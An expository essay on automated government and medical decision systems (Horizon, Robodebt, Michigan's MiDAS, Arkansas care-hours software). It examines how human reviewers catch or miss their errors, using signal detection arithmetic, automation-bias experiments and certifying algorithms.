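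The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It suggested that reform should cover evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of fraud-detection programs, and exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It placed breathalyser readings in the second group, although a breathalyser also calculates its result. The boundary may be hard to maintain, but there is a clear reason to want one, because courts handle many drink-driving cases.

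Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate of 10 March 2026 on an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Under the amendment, a court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, and that systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal courts in those countries had not ground to a halt. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of court procedure, though Arbuthnot said this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

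The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee writes those rules, and its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. That is a good objection to section 69 but a weaker one to the amendment, which would have required the court to be satisfied that the computer worked only when someone had a reasonable challenge to make. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers.

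The drafts are narrower than the amendment. They are meant to promote compliance with existing conditions in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, including section 129, which requires a party using a machine's output to prove that any information it depends on from a person was accurate. Section 129 addresses wrong inputs, but the subpostmaster in Dalmellington entered the right amount and the code recorded it repeatedly. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) assigned the changes to Part 20 of the rules, on hearsay. The committee made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) on 29 June, and most of them took effect on 5 October. They do not amend Part 20, and the presumption remains in force.

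Bringing back section 69 might not be enough either. In the 1990s, before Horizon and while section 69 still applied, some branches used a program called Capture. Lord Beamish told the Lords, as Parallel Parliament records, that Capture was also faulty and that the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office was opposing the appeal. If the campaigners are right, people were convicted on faulty accounts even when the law required proof that the computer worked. That proof could be slight, as in 1993, when the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly.

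### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Horizon's code did not work as its designers intended. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the computer worked as the government intended, but the rule it applied was wrong.

Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for each fortnight depended on what they earned in it. The tax office usually held only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt used income averaging, which meant dividing that total evenly among the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

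Suppose a person earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the income test, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, the first $100 of earnings doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
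|---|---|---|
| Earnings counted | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $450 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit she received | $600 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt comes to $5,850, but she reported her income truthfully and owes nothing. The calculation assigned half of her wages to a period when she earned none.

Averaging can also create a false debt for someone who stays on benefit all year. If she earns $2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next, she is due nothing for the first and $600 for the second. Averaging makes it $150 for each, which is $300 too little for the pair and adds up to a false debt of $3,900 over a year. Once wages are high enough to reduce the benefit to zero, earning more that fortnight makes no difference, but averaging moves the excess into fortnights where it does reduce the benefit. The method gives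 the right answer when earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

An official checking the woman's debt would find no error in the arithmetic. The tax record and the calculation both show an annual income of $26,000, because averaging preserves the total. She reported no earnings while on benefit, so she appears to have concealed her income. A payslip, or the date she left the job, would have shown the mistake.

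Before Robodebt, officials were expected to look for such evidence, for example by asking an employer for payroll records. Robodebt moved much of that work to the recipient, who might have to find payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. If she couldn't find them, or didn't receive the letter, the averaged figure was still used. The EDPS found that the employees who processed debt notices also had volume targets, but even with more time, an employee who had only the tax total would have approved the same debt.

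The scheme began as a pilot in 2015. By the end of 2016 it had drawn heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, an Australian financial regulator. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", as he told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. The scheme continued even though members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were unpublished and were not binding in later cases, so the government could lose a case, cancel that debt and keep averaging other people's income.

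The Australian government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. The government had already refunded money it had collected and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

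### Michigan and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but its accusations were more serious. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records and could decide that a mismatch was fraud.

Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. A worker who earned $1,300 a week for eight weeks, lost his job and claimed benefit for the other five therefore seemed to have earned $800 in every week of his claim. The agency then sent an online questionnaire asking whether he had intentionally given false information. If he didn't answer within about ten days, MiDAS could find him guilty of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using after they found work.

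The rule treated a missing reply as evidence of intent. The record showed a wage discrepancy and no reply whether the person was avoiding the questionnaire or had never seen it. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, and the agency collected it from wages and tax refunds.

For much of the scheme, no employee examined the automated findings before they took effect. The check was an appeal by the claimant, who had 30 days to file it and might first hear of the case when money was taken from his pay. In a review published in 2017, the agency reported that 85% of 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 findings in which employees had taken some part and found that 44% were wrong. Human involvement may have helped, but the agency hadn't assigned cases to employees at random, so the two groups could have differed in other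 ways. An employee who saw only the averaged wages and the missing reply had little reason to reject the finding.

Fully automated findings continued for about 22 months, until August 2015. Claimants' lawyers, a university law clinic and local journalists had noticed the same pattern in case after case, and a federal lawsuit that April put pressure on the agency to stop. The agency later refunded about $21 million. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

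### Arkansas and the hours of care

In the Arkansas case, the output was the number of hours of home care a person received each week. The state pays for care workers to help disabled and elderly people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Before January 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used her judgement to set the hours. After that, she entered the assessment answers into software, which placed the person in one of about two dozen groups, each with a fixed allowance.

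Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. The software allotted her 32, although her condition had not improved. About half the people on the programme lost hours and many others gained them, so a reduction alone did not indicate a fault. The state could describe the new system as fairer because a person's hours no longer depended on which nurse came to the house.

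The contractor's code failed to account properly for diabetes, and its mishandling of cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people. Some inputs were literally true but misleading. For example, an assessor could record that an amputee had no foot problems because he had no foot. The method of grouping people also came from research on paying nursing homes, which can balance a low allowance for one resident with a high allowance for another, whereas a woman living alone has only her own allowance.

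The nurse still met the person and could see what help they needed, but she could no longer change the hours. She could tell when a figure looked too low, but not which of her many answers had produced it. People could appeal, but the letters telling them about a cut did not explain it, and in 2016 a federal judge found the letters inadequate.

Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, a charity, exposed the coding errors by making the state explain in court the results of individual clients. In May 2018, about 28 months after the system was introduced, a state judge stopped its use because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. People therefore won whether or not the code had treated them correctly. The state moved to a different assessment system the following year.

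### Why nobody added the errors up

All four faults were fairly easy to see once someone compared several cases, but the people harmed were badly placed to do that. Subpostmasters worked in separate branches, and many kept a shortfall secret out of shame. Robodebt's recipients had nothing in common except having once claimed a benefit, and some of the people in Arkansas could not leave home without help. In Britain, Michigan and Arkansas, the pattern became clear only after a campaigner or lawyer gathered cases that the organisation had handled one at a time.

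Making accused people disprove the output made the system look more accurate than it was. Suppose a scheme raises 1,000 false debts, and 300 people find their old payslips and get the debt cancelled. The other 700 pay or don't reply. If the agency counts only successful challenges as errors, it will report that 70% of the debts were right, although all of them were wrong. Counting guilty pleas or unanswered questionnaires as confirmation hides errors in the same way.

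Treating a complaint as an individual matter is often reasonable. Suppose a helpline takes 2,000 calls a year about missing money, of which 1,900 come from callers' mistakes at the till and 100 from software faults. Staff who always assume the caller is at fault will be right 95% of the time, but they will dismiss all 100 software faults without having good reason to doubt any one answer. Someone would have to compare the calls, or test the system directly, to find what those 100 had in common.

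Robodebt shows that even this may not be enough. Critics had identified averaging as the cause within about two years of the pilot, and tribunal members were explaining the error when they decided cases. The department had the information it needed to recognise the pattern, but it kept raising the debts until late 2019.

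## Estimate how many errors a reviewer will catch

In the Horizon and Robodebt cases, the people checking a figure often had no evidence in front of them that it was wrong. Suppose every file at the benefits office does contain the payslips, letters and dates an official would need. The official will still miss some of the 200 wrong decisions a month and object to some of the 9,800 right ones.

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that she rejects, and her false-rejection rate is the share of right decisions that she rejects. The office needs to know both, because a reviewer who rejected every file would have a catch rate of 100%.

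### Sensitivity and readiness to object

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they object. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s, partly with radar operators in mind. An operator who reported every flicker on the screen would never miss an aircraft, even if he couldn't tell aircraft from noise.

The theory assumes that each file arouses some suspicion in the official. Even right decisions do, because a payslip may be blurred or a date may look odd. In the simplest version, suspicion follows one bell curve for right decisions and another for wrong ones. The two curves have the same width, but the one for wrong decisions is centered at a higher level of suspicion. The official objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks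 of the two curves. Her criterion, c, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between the peaks.

Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the office can work out both quantities from the catch rate, H, and the false-rejection rate, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area is to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% is to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. Because the curve is symmetric, z(16%) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate other values.

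Suppose the official catches 60% of the wrong decisions and rejects 5% of the right ones. Since z(60%) is 0.253 and z(5%) is −1.645, her d′ is about 1.90 and her c is about 0.70. If d′ were 0, she would reject right and wrong decisions equally often, and her review would be no better than chance. At 1.90, she is fairly good at telling them apart. If the office showed her one right and one wrong decision side by side, she would pick out the wrong one about 91% of the time. The positive c means she needs more evidence than a neutral reviewer before she objects.

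### The break-even condition

This fairly good, fairly cautious official catches 120 errors and misses 80. She also rejects 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which is 490. If each rejection reverses the decision, the month ends with 80 + 490 = 570 errors, nearly three times as many as the system made by itself.

The general condition takes a few lines to derive. Let N be the number of outputs and p the share that are wrong. Without review there are Np errors. With review, Np(1 − H) of them remain and the reviewer adds N(1 − p)F new ones. The total falls only if

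F(1 − p) < Hp

or, in words, if she rejects fewer right outputs than wrong ones. In the benefits office, a catch rate of 60% gives 0.60 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98, so her false-rejection rate has to be below about 1.2%. To manage that while still catching 60% of the errors, she would need a d′ of about 2.5.

She could also object less often. The table keeps her sensitivity at 1.90 and changes only her criterion.

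| Criterion (c) | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Errors caught | Right decisions rejected | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 17% | 166 | 1,679 | 1,713 |
| 0.70 | 60% | 5% | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| 1.62 | 25% | 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 2.05 | 14% | 0.14% | 27 | 13 | 186 |

The last row is the best she can do, because with this sensitivity no threshold brings the errors below about 186. A month of her work could therefore remove at most 14 errors. Telling her to be more vigilant would probably shift her threshold toward those in the rows above and result in more errors.

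Her results are much better if she reviews the right files. Suppose that her catch rate of 60% and her false-rejection rate of 5% apply equally to the straightforward claims and to those with irregular earnings:

| Claims | Errors before review | Errors caught | Right decisions rejected | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 straightforward | 45 | 27 | 448 | 466 |
| 1,000 irregular | 155 | 93 | 42 | 104 |

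On the irregular claims, the same official removes a third of the errors. Her false-rejection rate could rise to 11% on these claims before she did more harm than good, but it would have to stay below 0.3% on the straightforward ones.

The condition counts all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. The official in the example rejects about four correct decisions for each error she catches, so her review of all 10,000 files is worthwhile if correcting one of the system's errors matters more than four times as much as making a new one. That could be true of wrongful refusals. The condition also assumes that her objection is final. If the office instead sent the 610 rejected files to a specialist, at 30 minutes each, this would add 305 hours of work a month. A specialist who made no mistakes would reduce the total number of errors to the 80 that the official had missed.

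### Heart sounds and a failing system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical reviewers notice when a trusted system stops working. Each of 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from a system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its answers themselves so that it was correct for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the screen also showed the visual trace of a different recording, as an additional clue to the malfunction.

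The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, and the system's was always wrong in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Tossing a coin would have caught half. In the first block they rejected too many of the system's correct answers, since accepting every answer would have given them 90%.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the system's answer, which gave a measure of unaided performance. Unaided performance did not decline, so the later sounds were apparently no harder. From the second block onwards, participants' final answers were more accurate than the system's but less accurate than unaided answers. Having to answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help. In the last block, participants who did so got 52% right, while those who saw the system's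 answer at the start got 65% right.

Only six participants (12.5%) reported the decline in reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the figure rose to 37.5%.

Some arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose that a doctor classifies 75% of sounds correctly by herself, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. She will disagree with a system that is 90% accurate on about three sounds in ten, and with one that is 60% accurate on four or five in ten. She could easily attribute that difference to chance or a few difficult recordings. She also can't tell from a disagreement which of them is wrong. The participants seem to have doubted themselves first. Those who answered before seeing the advice lost confidence in their first answers sooner than they lost trust in the system, although those answers had not become less accurate.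 Schlicker and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative.

The researchers describe the participants as physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 23% were experienced doctors. Experience made no difference to the results, but with 11 experienced doctors the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The decline was also abrupt, from nearly perfect to always wrong within 40 sounds. It always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of the wrong answers in the last block from that of the mismatched picture. A real fault might be smaller and harder to notice, although a hospital would have more than ten cases to notice it in.

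### Adding a person to an accurate system

The heart-sound participants made the system worse when it was working well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, a system alone and the two together. The meta-analysis put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations.

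On average, people and systems together performed worse than whichever was better alone, with an effect size (g) of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. When people chose between fixed options, as the benefits official does, g was −0.27. The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the system (0.46), but it did worse than the system alone when the system outperformed people (−0.54).

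Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three accuracy figures each from two tasks in an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues:

| Task | System alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The system was equally accurate in both tasks, but on balance people added four errors per hundred cases with the hotel reviews and removed 17 per hundred with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule a system. In signal detection terms, they would have a higher d′ for detecting the system's errors.

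Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and "the better of the two" is a demanding benchmark. People with a system did considerably better than people working alone (0.64), so an office where officials decide everything could benefit from giving them a system's advice. The less favourable comparison applies to an office that already has an accurate system and wants to know what its officials add.

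Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better with such feedback (0.12) than without it (−0.17), mainly where the system also gave explanations. This evidence is weak because neither figure was clearly different from zero and no experiment varied only the feedback.

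The objection somewhat weakens general claims about human ability, but it is a weaker reason not to apply the results to a benefits office, because the official there gets hardly any feedback either. The office could change this by having specialists decide a sample of her cases again and showing her their decisions, which might be a better use of money than more training on automation bias.

#### Reluctance to accuse

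People can also lose the benefit of good advice by resisting it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people written statements about events such as car accidents and operations, some truthful and some containing lies. Each statement came with a score from a fictitious lie detector, from −50 (a confident judgement of deception) to +50 (a confident judgement of truth), and participants then gave their own score on the same scale. One group was told that the detector was 89% accurate and the other that it was 54% accurate, and its actual accuracy matched what each group was told.

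The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen truthful statement gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The accurate detector scored 0.90 by itself, but participants who had its advice scored only 0.76. Under the bell-curve assumption, this difference is equivalent to a drop in d′ from about 1.8 to 1.0. Participants with the poor detector scored 0.57, which was not reliably better than the detector's own 0.54.

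Participants moved the detector's score an average of 19 points towards truthfulness when it judged a statement to be a lie, but only 5 points the other way when it judged a statement truthful. They made the largest changes when the detector was most confident that a statement was a lie. The scale probably explains some of this, because a person who ignores the detector and answers near the middle will be further from an extreme score. It cannot explain all of it, because the size of the changes did not depend on the detector's confidence when it judged a statement truthful. Many people may have been unwilling to call someone a liar just because a computer had judged the statement to be a lie.

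That unwillingness, a high threshold for accusing, could be an advantage in an office where the system over-reports fraud. Most of the Michigan agency's fraud findings were wrong, so a reviewer reluctant to accuse would have helped. The same reluctance would do harm if the accusations were 89% accurate.

#### The worst advice gets no extra attention

A reviewer who catches only a few errors could still be useful if she catches the largest ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found no sign that participants did this in an online experiment with 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants predicted how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test, from 1 to 100, using nine facts about each pupil. They received a recommended rank from a statistical model or from another person. Some had to submit it unchanged, while others could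 adjust it.

Recommendations were off by 18.0 places on average when participants could adjust them, compared with 17.4 when left unchanged, a small but statistically significant loss. Participants adjusted 63% of the recommendations, so they were not just approving everything. But they adjusted only 60% of the worst quarter, which were wrong by at least 26 places, compared with 64% of the better ones. When they adjusted the worst ones, they also moved them less, by an average of 9.6 places compared with 11.3. It made no difference whether the advice came from the model or a person.

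The gap between 64% and 60% is small, and participants more plausibly failed to recognise the large errors than avoided correcting them. They had the same nine facts as the model, so if a pupil with an unpromising profile came near the top of the class, the model's low estimate would have looked reasonable to them.

### Wrong advice and trained reviewers

Experts have more to judge by, and several experiments have tested them with deliberately wrong medical advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported on 27 radiologists who read 50 breast X-rays and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each X-ray. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

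| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so an ordinary accuracy check on a well-functioning system would not have shown the difference. The figures in the last column only approximate catch rates, because a radiologist could reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one.

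*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on brain scans, in which experience mattered even more. When the system marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. The experiment had nine readers, and each percentage is based on 30 readings, so it can't establish that experienced readers are immune. The results for Dratsch's radiologists suggest that they are not.

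A system can also mislead a reviewer by marking nothing. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists in one experiment detected a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the system had wrongly cleared the scan. Eye tracking indicated that they spent less time looking at those cancers, so they may have missed some of them because they never noticed anything to judge.

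*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which researchers in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered critical evaluation of its output. Between June and August 2025, each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model, as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

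Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The second group's result combines three cases with sound recommendations and three with flawed ones. If these physicians matched the first group on the three sound ones, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

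All 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial does not show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. Still, given these results, a hospital cannot assume that doctors with 20 hours of training will catch most of a model's errors.

### Rare errors, busy reviewers and a good record

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than the benefits office does, which matters because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

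Trained people also miss more targets when targets are rare, as radiologists and American airport screeners did in experiments cited by *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The effect can also apply to one rare type of target among more common ones. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the benefits office, the coding fault that produces 40 errors a month affects only 0.4% of decisions, so an official could become quite good at noticing missing payslips and still overlook the fault.

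Part of this effect is a sensible response to the odds. If half of all decisions were wrong, an official with a d′ of 1.90 would make the fewest mistakes by catching 83% of the wrong decisions and rejecting 17% of the right ones. If only 2% were wrong, she would make the fewest by catching just 14% of them. Her ability is the same in both cases, but when errors are rare, a doubtful-looking file is much more likely to be right. This reasoning fails when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A radiologist who dismissed most suspicious shadows because cancer is rare would have a high accuracy score, but some patients would die of cancers she missed.

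People also stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's thoughts drifted as they searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, better attention could reduce both missed errors and false rejections, whereas a lower threshold catches more errors but also causes more false rejections.

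Lowering the threshold is easier. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and other researchers to reduce the effect, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people detect more of the rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

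Sorting the files changes how common errors are among those the official reviews. If she reviews only the irregular claims, 15.5% of the decisions she sees will be wrong instead of 2%, and she will probably object more readily. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that radiologists may react the same way when software sends them a list with an unusually high share of cancers. The office should therefore measure her catch rate and false-rejection rate again after any such change, since the old figures came from a different mix of files.

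A heavy workload can make a reviewer look worse at spotting errors than she is. Suppose the official has time to read only one file in five and approves the rest unread. On the files she reads, she still catches 60% of the errors and rejects 5% of the right decisions. Across all the month's files, her catch rate is 12%, her false-rejection rate is 1%, and her apparent d′ falls from 1.90 to 1.15. An office with only the monthly totals might send her for training, even though her judgement is as good as before and she needs more time.

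Long reliance on an accurate system may increase a reviewer's trust in it, as Schlicker and colleagues note. This becomes a risk if the system changes and she keeps reviewing it in the same way. Suppose that a faulty update raises the benefits system's errors from 200 to 1,000 a month. An official who kept the threshold that was best for 200 errors would leave about 877 uncorrected. If she knew about the change and adjusted her threshold, she could reduce that to about 741 with the same ability. Both results are poor, so the office would do better to find and undo the update than to rely on her to correct its effects.

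### From the laboratory to the office

The benefits office can't use the catch rate from any of these experiments as its own. The researchers needed known answers and enough errors to count, so they made errors common. Three in ten of Dratsch's later suggestions were wrong, and so were half of the altered set in the Pakistani trial. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the mammography figures to practice because errors were so common and because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. Real errors are usually rarer, which would lower the catch rate. Planted errors may also be more or less obvious than the errors a real system produces.

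Other differences favour officials over participants in experiments. An official can telephone an employer, while a doctor listening to recordings on a laptop cannot examine the patient or ask a colleague. She may also take more care when a family's income depends on her answer than a volunteer does for a small bonus. However, she is still reviewing files on her 200th working day of the year, when any novelty has long worn off. An hour-long experiment cannot measure the net effect of these differences.

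Records from practice have a different weakness, because they often show only how many times people agreed with a system. Prison staff in Catalonia agree with RisCanvi, a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. As in Poland, this rate does not show how many errors they catch. The benefits official who rejects the system's choice in 610 files a month, catching 120 errors, agrees with it 93.9% of the time. A colleague who rejected its choice in 610 files at random would have the same agreement rate but catch only about 12 errors.

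To estimate the official's catch rate, the office has to re-examine files she approved as well as those she rejected. Specialists can decide all 610 rejected files again and will find that 120 of her objections were justified. The other 80 errors are scattered among the 9,390 files she approved. If the specialists reopen 500 of those at random, they can expect to find about four errors. But they could find four by chance whether she missed about 20 errors or about 190, so her catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 85%. The office can narrow that range by reopening several thousand files, by pooling the results of many months, or by placing known errors among her cases and counting how many she rejects.

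## Check a calculation without knowing how it was done

Reviewers who judge outputs by how suspicious they look miss many errors and reject many right answers. But the benefits system does some calculations, and a simple test can often expose a wrong one without relying on suspicion.

Checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take a while by hand. But if a computer gives the answer 83 and 97, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing whether the computer used a theorem or tried every number in turn.

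Checking an answer is not always easier than calculating it. Checking the sum of a column usually means adding it up again, which takes as long as the first time. An official can easily add up the length of a program's route through 60 towns, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that no shorter route exists. A prediction that a borrower will repay cannot be checked by calculation.

The theory of program checking comes from Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan. Their 1989 paper, *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, proposed a checker that examines a program's answer to one input and may also run the program on other inputs it selects. The checker should almost always accept the answer if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject it if that particular answer is wrong.

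One example involves networks, which are sets of numbered points joined by lines. Suppose a program reports that two networks differ in structure, meaning that no renumbering would make them the same. The checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its numbers and asks the program whether the result has the same structure as the first network. If the two networks differ, a correct program will answer correctly every time. If they have the same structure, the shuffled network gives no information about which one the checker picked, so in each round the program has a 50% chance of giving an answer that doesn't match the checker's pick. The chance that its answers match in all 20 of 20 rounds is about one in a million.

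### Answers that come with a certificate

An answer is easier to check if the program also returns a certificate, which is extra information that lets a simple test confirm the answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a survey of such programs, uses the greatest common divisor as an introductory example.

Suppose a program reports that the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 198 is 18. It also returns the numbers 4 and −5, because

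4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

The official first confirms that 18 divides both numbers: 252 = 14 · 18 and 198 = 11 · 18. She then checks that no larger number divides both. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 · 252 and 5 · 198, and therefore their difference, which is 18. No number larger than 18 divides 18, so 18 is the greatest common divisor.

A faulty program could not pass this check with a wrong answer. If it returned 9, which also divides both numbers, it would fail because no multiples of 252 and 198 differ by 9. Every such difference is a multiple of 18. If it returned 36, it could supply the multipliers 8 and −10, but it would fail because 36 does not divide 198.

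A yes and a no may need different certificates. Suppose an office wants to divide its staff into two teams so that nobody shares a team with a relative. If a program finds such a division, the two lists of names are the certificate. If it reports that none exists, it can return a ring with an odd number of people, each related to the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, but with an odd number of people, the last would be on the same team as the first, who is a relative. An official checking the answer has to understand why such a ring rules out a solution. She doesn't have to know how the program found the ring, or that one exists whenever there is no solution, which is harder to prove.

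Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted certificates after an embarrassing bug in LEDA, their software library. One of its programs tested whether a network could be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Mehlhorn and Näher took several days to find the bug, according to McConnell and colleagues. The published method was correct, but the program implemented it incorrectly, and users had trusted its answers partly because they knew the method was sound. The corrected version returned evidence for "no" answers as well as "yes" answers.

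Certificates also let a supplier keep its program confidential and publish only the checker, as Mehlhorn points out in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms*. This would satisfy a customer who only wants to know that the sums are right, but not everyone who wanted to see Ofqual's algorithm or SCHUFA's weights, some of whom also wanted to know whether the method was fair.

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms and argue that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. This standard is hard to meet because, by their own account, many problems have no known certificate. They prove that almost any program could in theory return a weak kind of certificate, but the construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which users usually lack. A failed check also does not show that the answer is wrong, because the error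 may be only in the certificate.

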